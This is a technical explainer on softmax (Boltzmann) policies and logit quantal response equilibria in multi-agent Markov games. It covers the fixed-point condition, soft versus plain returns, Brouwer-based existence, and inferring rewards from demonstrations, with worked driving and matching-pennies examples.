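# Generalized Boltzmann policies in multi-agent games: the fixed-point condition and learning from demonstrations

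## Background: games over time, returns and softmax choice

A Boltzmann policy, or softmax policy, chooses actions at random, and the probability of each action grows exponentially with its expected value. For a single agent, the policy is easy to compute once the values are available. In a game with several agents, an action's value depends on what the others do, so each agent's probabilities depend on everyone else's, and the policies together must solve a system of equations. Game theorists call the solutions logit quantal response equilibria. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, use the term "generalized Boltzmann policy" for a policy that solves the system when a critic, a function learned from data, supplies the values. They aim to use recordings of agents' actions to infer what the agents want.

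### Markov games and returns

The setting is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. It has a set of states, $n$ agents and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all agents see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions, which form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Both the reward and the transition depend on every agent's action. With one agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

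The definition doesn't require the agents to be rivals or partners. Haynam and colleagues test their method on a simulated four-way intersection where each of four cars can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. A car receives a reward of 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision. All four drivers benefit from avoiding a crash, but each would like to go first. Games that mix common and opposed interests like this are general-sum games, unlike zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

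An individual policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. It depends only on the current state. The joint policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each combination of actions, and it is the product of the individual policies when agents randomize independently. For example, if two drivers each pull out with probability 0.5, independently, both pull out a quarter of the time. A traffic light can coordinate them so that each pulls out half the time but never at the same time as the other. No product of individual policies can produce this joint policy.

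Agents care about later rewards as well as immediate ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each reward by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The return of agent $i$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, given a state, a joint action and the joint policy that everyone follows afterwards:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right].$$

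The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random moves of the game and the agents' later random choices. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Averaging the return over the joint actions that $\pi$ produces in state $s$ gives the state value $V_i^{\pi}(s)$, and the two quantities define each other recursively:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

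A return is thus the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Suppose that every agent except $i$ keeps to a fixed policy. The others' actions are then another source of chance, and averaging over them gives rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and agent $i$'s own action, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains. This leaves a one-agent problem. A policy that achieves the highest possible value in it from every state is a best response to the others.

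A Nash equilibrium is a combination of independent policies in which each is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it for single-round games. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that an equilibrium point always exists by applying a fixed-point theorem to the map from each combination to the set of combinations that counter it. Shapley proved existence for two-player zero-sum Markov games, and Fink later extended this to general-sum games with any number of players, as Deng and colleagues recount.

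Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each decides once whether to drive or wait. Waiting is worth 0. Driving is worth 2 if the other driver waits and −4 if both drive. If the other driver drives with probability $q$, driving has an expected value of $2(1-q) - 4q = 2 - 6q$, so the best response is to drive when $q$ is below one third and to wait when it is above. The game has three Nash equilibria: the first driver drives and the second waits, the reverse, or each drives with probability one third. Each driver's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium they play. Nash observed that a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, but that this can fail in other games.

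Finding an equilibrium is harder than proving that one exists. Deng and colleagues showed that approximating an equilibrium in a Markov game is in the same complexity class as approximating one in a one-round game, and a fast general algorithm for problems in this class is unlikely. Agents that adjust to each other will not necessarily reach equilibrium either. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process meeting a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

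A more immediate problem for explaining recorded behaviour is that Nash equilibrium leaves no room for mistakes, as Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the equilibrium where the second driver always waits, a recording of that driver pulling out has probability zero, so the model cannot explain how it happened.

### Softmax choice

Softmax choice gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. If action $a$ has value $q(a)$, the rule is

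$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda q(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\lambda q(b))}.$$

The denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent favors higher-valued actions. With two actions of value 1 and 0, an agent picks the better one with probability 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.731 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.993 at $\lambda = 5$. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the agent's choice approaches an exact best response. Many authors use the inverse, $1/\lambda$, and call it the temperature, a term from the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

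Only differences in value matter. The odds of one action against another are $\exp(\lambda(q(a)-q(b)))$, so adding 100 to every value changes nothing.

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice among many increasing functions. One justification starts from entropy, a measure of how random a choice is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

with the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one action is certain, and for $m$ actions it reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when all are equally likely. Now suppose that an agent picks its probabilities to maximize expected value plus entropy divided by $\lambda$:

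$$\sum_a p(a)q(a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(p), \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_a p(a) = 1.$$

To solve this, attach a multiplier $\mu$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero:

$$q(a) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log p(a) + 1\right) - \mu = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log p(a) = \lambda q(a) - (1 + \lambda\mu)$. The bracketed term is the same for every action, so $p(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda q(a))$. The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the normalizing constant and gives the softmax. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this derivation in terms of the temperature and show that the softmax is the only maximizer because the objective is strictly concave.

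Substituting the softmax back into the objective gives the best attainable total,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_a \exp(\lambda q(a)).$$

For the actions worth 1 and 0 at $\lambda = 1$, this expression equals $\log(e+1) \approx 1.313$, the sum of an expected value of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582. Always taking the better action would total 1, and choosing by a fair coin toss would total about 1.193. The expression is called a "soft" maximum because it is never below the largest $q(a)$, exceeds it by at most $(\log m)/\lambda$, and approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda = 5$, the same two actions give 1.001.

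Researchers add the entropy term for different reasons. In reinforcement learning it keeps an agent exploring, and Nachum and colleagues cite evidence that it helps prevent training from settling too early on a poor policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to model error. The demonstrator behaves as if rewarded for randomness, so the modeller can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The formula then only has to describe how often people choose badly, and the modeller need not assume that they enjoy being random.

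### One agent over time

When choices follow one another, today's value has to take account of tomorrow's randomness. For a single agent the soft Bellman equations do this:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_a\exp\left(\lambda Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)\right),$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\lambda\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)\right)\right).$$

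In the equation for the soft return $Q^{\text{soft}}$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, the sum averages the soft value over possible next states, and $\gamma$ discounts that average for the delay. The equation for the soft value $V^{\text{soft}}$ replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a soft maximum. In the soft maximum, the exponential gives high-return actions the most weight, the sum combines all the actions, and the logarithm and the factor $1/\lambda$ convert the result back to units of reward. The policy is again a softmax, normalized by the soft value, so an action becomes less likely the further its soft return falls below the soft value of the state.

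Soft values include the entropy bonus for the agent's own future choices as well as reward, so they favour states that leave several good options open. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that an agent can move, with no immediate reward, either to a state with one action of soft return 1 or to a state with two such actions. An agent that maximized ordinary return would be indifferent. The soft value of the second state is higher by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so after discounting, the soft agent picks it with probability 0.65.

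The equations are circular because values depend on later values, but Nachum and colleagues proved that for one agent they have exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. When the equations are applied to any two guesses at the state values, the soft maximum never widens the largest gap between them, and discounting multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore bring all guesses closer to the same solution. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds cut the initial error to less than a tenth. If the task has a fixed last step, one can start there and work backwards.

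### Learning from demonstrations

So far we have derived behaviour from given rewards, but often an observer has only the behaviour. A dataset of demonstrations for a Markov game records runs of the game, listing the states and the actions every agent took in them. Haynam and colleagues store each transition as a state, a joint action and the next state, with a record of which agent took which action, but no rewards. Yu and colleagues also assume that the learner cannot obtain more data from the demonstrators.

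Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to copy the policy from such data, treats the task as ordinary prediction of actions from states. If a driver waited in 30 of 40 recorded visits to the same state, the cloned policy waits there with probability 0.75. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version that seeks a reward whose soft-optimal policy, the one that solves the soft Bellman equations, imitates the expert. Under softmax choice with $\lambda = 1$, the same 30 waits out of 40 mean that waiting was worth $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ more than driving, and it remains to work out how much of that gap comes from immediate rewards and how much from later ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes both methods as imitation learning, while Yu and colleagues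 use the term only for copying the policy, which is clearer when comparing the two.

Gleave and Toyer describe a standard procedure for learning one agent's reward from demonstrations. It models the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features of states and actions, such as speed or distance to the next car. Starting from a guess at the weights, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations, compares the resulting policy's discounted feature totals with those in the demonstrations, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. For rewards of this form, this amounts to searching for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The search is possible because softmax gives every action some probability, including bad ones.

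Inferring rewards takes more computation than cloning a policy. A cloned policy covers only the kinds of situation in the recordings, while inferred rewards let an observer work out what the agent would do when circumstances change. But many different rewards fit the same behaviour, even with only one agent.

### Several agents at once

Other agents complicate the prediction of behaviour and the inference of rewards. If their policies are fixed, the entropy argument still applies to the agent responding to them. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, state that in a two-player, one-round game, a player's best response under an entropy bonus is the softmax of its expected reward, with the expectation taken over the opponent's actions. At the crossing, a driver with $\lambda = 1$ whose opponent goes with probability $q$ therefore goes with probability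 $1/(1+\exp(-(2-6q)))$.

What we can infer about rewards from the data now depends on the opponent's policy. Suppose the driver who waited 30 times out of 40 was at this crossing. Driving must then have been worth 1.10 less than waiting. A crash penalty of 4 fits this record if the other driver went about 52% of the time. If the other driver went only 25% of the time, the penalty must have been about 10.4.

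Fixing the opponent's policy is also a simplification, because the opponent is choosing too. The value of going to each driver depends on how often the other goes. The single-agent proof of a unique solution does not cover this case, since it takes the rewards and transitions as given, and here a change in one driver's policy alters the averaged rewards that the other faces. Suppose the second driver goes with probability 0.5. The first driver's softmax response is to go with probability 0.269. The second driver's response to that is 0.595, to which the first responds with 0.172, and the second with 0.725. Each response changes the policy that the other driver was responding to, so the two policies are consistent only if each is the softmax response to the other.

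## The fixed-point condition on a joint policy

Some pairs of policies at the crossing are consistent, meaning that each policy is the softmax response to the other. If both drivers go with probability 0.40, going is worth $2 - 6 \times 0.40 = -0.40$ to each of them, and at $\lambda = 1$ the softmax response to that value is to go with probability 0.40. The fixed-point condition requires this consistency for any number of agents, in every state of a Markov game.

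### The condition and its symbols

Suppose that agents randomize independently and follow the joint policy $\pi$. The condition is that, for every agent $i$, state $s$ and action $a_i$,

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda\, \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)\right)}{\sum_{b_i} \exp\left(\lambda\, \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,b_i)\right)},$$

$$\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

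The symbol $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of all agents except $i$, and their joint probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the product of those agents' individual probabilities. The value $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s return when the agents take actions $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. Averaging it over $a_{-i}$ gives $\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$, the return agent $i$ can expect from $a_i$ before knowing what the others will do. At the four-car intersection, where each car has three actions, this average has 27 terms. The first equation is the softmax rule applied to these averages, with $b_i$ running over all of agent $i$'s actions.

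The average belongs inside the exponential because the agents move simultaneously, so each can respond to the others' policies but not to their actions. Haynam and colleagues include the average. Yu and colleagues print a similar formula without it, so $a_{-i}$ appears on the right-hand side but not on the left. Taken literally, their formula requires the probability to be the same whatever the others do. That is impossible at the crossing, where going is worth 2 if the other driver waits and −4 otherwise.

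The right-hand side of the condition depends on the joint policy $\pi$ in two ways. The other agents' probabilities in state $s$ are the weights in the average, and the return $Q_i^{\pi}$ depends on what every agent, including agent $i$, does from the next step on. Computing $\pi_i$ from the condition therefore requires already having $\pi$, so all the equations have to hold at once. With $n$ agents, $m$ actions each and $|S|$ states, there are $n|S|(m-1)$ unknown probabilities and as many equations. For example, four cars with three actions each and a thousand states give 8,000 unknowns.

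*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the equations for two players as a coupled nonlinear system, so it computes the equilibrium by convex optimization instead. Haynam and colleagues likewise note that the condition does not show explicitly how to construct the policies. Checking a candidate is much easier, since it only requires computing the candidate's returns, taking the softmax and comparing the result with the candidate.

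### Matching pennies with unequal stakes

In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. The row player wins if the choices match, and the column player wins if they don't. In the version below, from an experiment by Ochs, the row player gains about four times as much from one match as from the other. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
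| **Top** | 1.1141, 0 | 0, 1.1141 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1.1141 | 0.2785, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. Top is worth $1.1141q$ to the row player and Bottom is worth $0.2785(1-q)$, so Top's advantage is $1.3926q - 0.2785$. Left is worth $1.1141(1-p)$ to the column player and Right is worth $1.1141p$, so Left's advantage is $1.1141(1-2p)$. With two actions, the softmax depends only on the advantage, and the fixed-point condition comes down to two equations:

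$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda(1.3926q - 0.2785)\right)}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-1.1141\lambda(1-2p)\right)}.$$

*Quantal response equilibria*, a documentation page for the game-theory software Gambit, gives the solution at $\lambda = 1$ as $p = 0.587$ and $q = 0.452$. Against $q = 0.452$, Top is worth 0.5036 to the row player and Bottom 0.1526. Their exponentials are 1.655 and 1.165, and $1.655/(1.655+1.165) = 0.587$, which matches $p$. Against $p = 0.587$, Left is worth 0.4601 to the column player and Right 0.6540. Their exponentials are 1.584 and 1.923, and $1.584/(1.584+1.923) = 0.452$, which matches $q$, so each policy is the softmax response to the other.

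The table shows how the solution changes as $\lambda$ grows. The probabilities for $\lambda = 1$, $2$ and $3$ and the Nash limit come from Gambit, and the row for $\lambda = 10$ comes from solving the two equations numerically.

| $\lambda$ | Top, $p$ | Left, $q$ | Top's advantage | $\lambda$ × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
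| 2 | 0.618 | 0.372 | 0.240 | 0.479 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.314 | 0.159 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.558 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.232 |
| Nash limit | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ increases, the column player's probability falls steadily from 0.5 to its Nash value of 0.2. The row player's probability starts at its Nash value of 0.5, rises to about 0.619 near $\lambda = 2.4$, and then returns to 0.5. So a more rational player isn't always closer to Nash equilibrium.

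The last column of the table, the log odds of Top against Bottom, explains the detour. When both players choose at random, Top is worth 0.418 more than Bottom, so a row player who is even slightly sensitive to value favours Top. The column player has no reason to favour either action until the row player does this, and then begins to favour Right, which reduces Top's advantage. At first $\lambda$ grows faster than the advantage shrinks, so $p$ rises. Beyond the peak the advantage shrinks faster, so $p$ falls. In the Nash equilibrium the column player is willing to randomize only if Left and Right are worth the same, which requires $p = 0.5$ however much the row player stands to win with Top.

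The row player's behaviour alone therefore can't identify $\lambda$ in this game. If the row player chooses Top 60% of the time, both $\lambda \approx 1.27$ and $\lambda \approx 4.6$ fit. The column player chooses Left 43% of the time at the lower value and 26% at the higher one, so its behaviour can distinguish the two.

### Plain and soft returns

When the game continues after the first move, the condition has two versions. They share the softmax and the average over the others' actions, but they value the future differently. The plain version uses the ordinary return, in which the value of a later state is the average return over the joint actions there:

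$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The soft version adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's own choice in every later state:

$$Q_i^{\text{soft},\pi}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i^{\text{soft},\pi}(s'),$$

$$V_i^{\text{soft},\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_i^{\text{soft},\pi}(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)).$$

If agent $i$'s policy is the softmax of its averaged soft return, its soft value equals the soft maximum, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{a_i}\exp(\lambda \bar{Q}_i^{\text{soft},\pi}(s,a_i))$, as in the single-agent case. In a soft solution, each agent therefore maximizes the long-run total of its rewards and entropy bonuses, given the other agents' policies.

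In a plain solution, the agent chooses by softmax at each step but has no such long-run objective. It values each option by the rewards that will follow, given how everyone will actually play, including its own later mistakes. Those mistakes lower the option's value, and only the soft version has an entropy bonus to offset them.

The two versions agree in a one-shot game because there are no later states, so both returns equal the immediate reward. The softmax already accounts for the entropy of the current choice, so *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) describes the one-shot solution in two equivalent ways, as mutual softmax responses and as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff includes an entropy bonus.

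They can differ once the game has a second step. Suppose the row player first chooses between a sure payment of 0.5, which ends the game, and the matching pennies game above, which the two players then play at the second step. The column player makes no choice at the first step. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

The last step is a one-shot game, so in both versions the row player chooses Top with probability 0.587 and the column player chooses Left with probability 0.452. The row player's expected payoff is 0.358, which is the plain value of the pennies game. Adding the entropy of its choice, 0.678, gives the soft value of 1.036.

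After discounting, the plain return from entering is 0.323, which is less than the sure payment, and the row player enters with probability 0.456. If the soft return of 0.933 is used instead, the row player enters with probability 0.607, so entering becomes the more frequent choice.

The choice between the soft and plain versions changes the inferred rewards. Suppose an observer doesn't know the sure payment but sees the row player enter 60.7% of the time. The observer would correctly infer a payment of 0.5 using the soft version, but would infer −0.11, a fine for staying out, using the plain version.

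A larger $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily close this gap, because the entropy bonus is proportional to $1/\lambda$ and the softmax multiplies it by $\lambda$, which cancels the scaling. In this example, the soft odds of entering are $\exp(\gamma H)$ times the plain odds, where $H$ is the entropy of the row player's choice in the pennies game. This factor is 1.84 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.85 at $\lambda = 10$, because the row player still chooses almost evenly between Top and Bottom. Both probabilities of entering fall towards zero as $\lambda$ grows, since the sure payment is worth more than the game. At $\lambda = 10$ they are 0.051 in the plain version and 0.091 in the soft version. The two versions would agree exactly if every first move led to the same expected later entropy, because adding the same amount to every option leaves a softmax unchanged.

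### Which version researchers use

The plain version follows *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998), which extends quantal response equilibrium to games played in stages by treating the choice at each decision point as if a separate agent made it. Yu and colleagues use the plain return to define the equilibrium for Markov games, and Ma uses it for games with a fixed last step. Ma solves the last step in every state as a one-shot game, takes the resulting expected payoffs as the values of those states, and works backwards without adding an entropy bonus.

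Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the soft version with $\lambda = 1$ in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*. In their games, each player moves through its own set of states, and each player's reward depends on how often the other players visit each state and take each action. They point out that earlier definitions of quantal response equilibrium for Markov games were inconsistent with the soft value.

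Work on two-player zero-sum games uses a third recurrence. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, and Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, infer payoffs from the behaviour of two opponents, and both groups define a single value that one player maximizes and the other minimizes. If the players' policies are $\mu$ and $\nu$, that value is, with $1/\lambda$ as the temperature,

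$$V(s) = \sum_{a,b}\mu(a \mid s)\,\nu(b \mid s)\,Q(s,a,b) + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(\mu(\cdot \mid s)) - \frac{1}{\lambda}H(\nu(\cdot \mid s)).$$

When each player receives an entropy bonus, subtracting the opponent's bonus from that player's payoff keeps the game zero-sum. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) also defines the equilibrium by the minimax value of an entropy-regularized game.

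Subtracting the opponent's entropy doesn't affect a player's current choice, because the player can't change the opponent's current entropy. It can affect the choice one step earlier, when the player's action influences which state comes next. In ordinary matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability at every $\lambda$. Their entropies cancel, so the game is worth 0 to each, as it is without the entropy terms. If each player counted only its own entropy, the game would be worth $0.693/\lambda$ to both.

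Other papers use the plain and soft versions together. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which simulates road traffic with imperfectly rational drivers, defines the equilibrium with the plain return. It then states as a proposition that the softmax response is the same as the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy over time. This is true in a one-shot game but false in general. In the two-step example, the softmax response to plain returns enters with probability 0.456, while the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy enters with probability 0.607.

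Haynam and colleagues make the same switch. They state the condition with the true expected discounted return, then derive their learning method from soft values. They also give entropy a weight of 1 instead of $1/\lambda$, which matches the policy only when $\lambda = 1$. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0, the policy that maximizes value plus entropy picks the better action with probability 0.731, while a softmax with $\lambda = 2$ picks it with probability 0.881. Setting $\lambda = 1$ or weighting entropy by $1/\lambda$ removes this mismatch, but the solution still satisfies the soft version of the condition, not the plain version they started from.

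### Why a solution always exists

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) showed in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* that one-round games always have a quantal response equilibrium. The same holds for discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a nonempty, compact and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. A set in such a space is compact if it is closed and bounded, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

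The crossing example shows the theorem in one dimension. If both drivers go with probability $q$, the softmax response is $f(q) = 1/(1+\exp(-(2-6q)))$. It is 0.881 at $q = 0$ and 0.018 at $q = 1$, so $f(q)$ starts above $q$ and ends below it. Because $f$ is continuous, it must equal $q$ somewhere in between, and it does so at $q = 0.40$.

For the general case, take the set of all lists of individual policies, with one probability distribution for each agent in each state. The set is closed and bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. It is also convex, because mixing two lists agent by agent and state by state gives another valid list. For example, suppose the first driver goes and the second waits in one list, and the reverse happens in the other. Mixing the lists equally gives two drivers who each go half the time, independently. Mixing the joint distributions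 instead wouldn't work, because it would give the traffic light, which no pair of independent policies can produce.

The response map replaces every agent's policy with that agent's softmax response to the current joint policy. The result is also a list of individual policies, so the map sends the set of such lists to itself. A joint policy satisfies the fixed-point condition exactly when the map leaves it unchanged.

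It remains to show that the map is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policies cause only small changes in the responses. Take two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ whose probabilities in any state differ by at most $\delta$ in total, summed over joint actions. Let $R$ be the largest reward in absolute value, and let $D$ be the largest difference between $V_i^{\pi}$ and $V_i^{\pi'}$ in any state. The difference in one state splits into two parts:

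$$V_i^{\pi}(s) - V_i^{\pi'}(s) = \sum_a\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right)Q_i^{\pi'}(s,a)$$
$$\qquad + \;\gamma\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\left(V_i^{\pi}(s') - V_i^{\pi'}(s')\right).$$

The first sum is the effect of acting differently now. No return exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so this part is at most $\delta R/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the effect of acting differently later, and it is at most $\gamma D$. Hence $D \le \delta R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, which rearranges to

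$$D \le \frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The difference in values shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. The returns, their averages over the others' actions and the softmax are also continuous, so the whole map is continuous and a solution exists by Brouwer's theorem. The theorem doesn't give the number of solutions or a way to reach one. In the drivers' case, alternating responses moved away from the solution at 0.40.

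The bound also shows why the discount factor has to be below one. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, values can change by up to 100 times $\delta$, and the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose an agent can either wait, with a reward of 0, or leave, with a reward of 1, which ends the game. Without discounting, any policy with a fixed positive chance of leaving at each step has a value of 1, because the agent eventually leaves, so the value jumps to 0 when that chance reaches zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a 1% chance of leaving at each step has a value of 0.092, and the value falls smoothly to zero with the chance. Games with a fixed last step don't need discounting, since their returns are finite sums.

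The same proof works for the soft version. Entropy is continuous in the probabilities, even where some are zero, and is at most $\log m$, so the soft returns are also bounded and continuous.

Pham and colleagues extend the argument to continuous states and actions, using Glicksberg's generalization of Brouwer's theorem. Their proof has a gap. They show that the policies form a compact set under weak convergence, but their continuity bound requires closeness in total variation, which is stricter. For example, two policies that always choose slightly different speeds are close under weak convergence but as far apart as possible in total variation. The gap doesn't arise with finitely many states and actions, because the two notions of closeness then coincide.

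Exact best responses, the limit of infinite $\lambda$, don't form a continuous map. At the crossing, the best response jumps from going to waiting when the other driver's probability of going passes one third, and at exactly one third every policy is a best response. Nash's 1950 proof handled this by using sets of responses, whereas a softmax response is always a single policy.

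## The link to quantal response equilibrium

The entropy bonus is one way to derive softmax choice. Economists derived the same formula from a model in which each player always picks the option that looks best, but random disturbances affect how good each option looks. In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey applied this model to games and called a consistent set of choices a quantal response equilibrium. "Quantal" means that players choose from a discrete set of options.

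### Random shocks and correct beliefs

The idea behind quantal response equilibrium comes from psychology. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but their answers approach a coin toss as it shrinks (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*). A simple explanation is that they perceive each light's intensity with a random shock added, and report whichever light seems brighter. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of intensities.

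Suppose player $i$ faces opponents who follow the joint policy $\pi$, so that action $a_i$ has expected payoff $\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(a_i)$. The player sees

$$\hat{Q}_i(a_i) = \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(a_i) + \varepsilon_i(a_i)$$

and picks the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_i$. The shocks $\varepsilon_i$ have mean zero, and only player $i$ observes them. To everyone else the player's choice is therefore random, with probabilities that depend on the expected payoffs and on the distribution of the shocks. In equilibrium these probabilities must equal those in $\pi$, which means that the players have correct beliefs about how often their opponents choose each action.

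Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain that the shocks can represent errors in working out payoffs, or costs and tastes that the modeller has left out. If they are costs or tastes, the players are not making mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, showed that the equilibrium is then equivalent to one in which players best respond in a game with private information about payoffs. This reading requires the shocks to be independent across players. If fog made both drivers at the crossing cautious at the same moments, their actions would be correlated, and a product of individual policies could not describe them.

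### From extreme-value shocks to the softmax

The softmax follows if each shock is $1/\lambda$ times an independent draw from the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution. A draw is below $x$ with probability $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. The distribution's mean is about 0.577 instead of zero, but subtracting the same constant from every shock doesn't change which option is best.

Write $q(a)$ for the expected payoff of action $a$, and suppose that its draw is $x$. Action $a$ beats another action $b$ if the draw for $b$ is below $x + \lambda(q(a)-q(b))$. The draws are independent, so the probability that $a$ beats all the others is a product of values of $F$. Averaging over $x$, which has density $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

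$$p(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\prod_{b \neq a}\exp\left(-e^{-x}e^{-\lambda(q(a)-q(b))}\right)dx.$$

The exponents add up to $-e^{-x}S$, where $S = \sum_b \exp(\lambda(q(b)-q(a)))$ and the sum includes $b = a$. Substituting $u = e^{-x}$ leaves

$$p(a) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-uS}\,du = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{\exp(\lambda q(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda q(b))}.$$

With these shocks, requiring correct beliefs gives exactly the fixed-point condition for a one-shot game, and its solutions are the logit quantal response equilibria. At the crossing with $\lambda = 1$, going is worth 0.40 less than waiting when both drivers go with probability 0.40. A driver therefore goes when the shock to going exceeds the shock to waiting by more than 0.40, which happens 40% of the time. The standard deviation of each shock is about $1.28/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means smaller shocks. Other shock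 distributions give other response functions, such as the probit model for normal shocks.

### Games played in stages

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 extension assigns a separate agent to each decision point, each with its own shocks. Later shocks affect which actions the agents choose but do not count as payoffs, so returns follow the plain recurrence.

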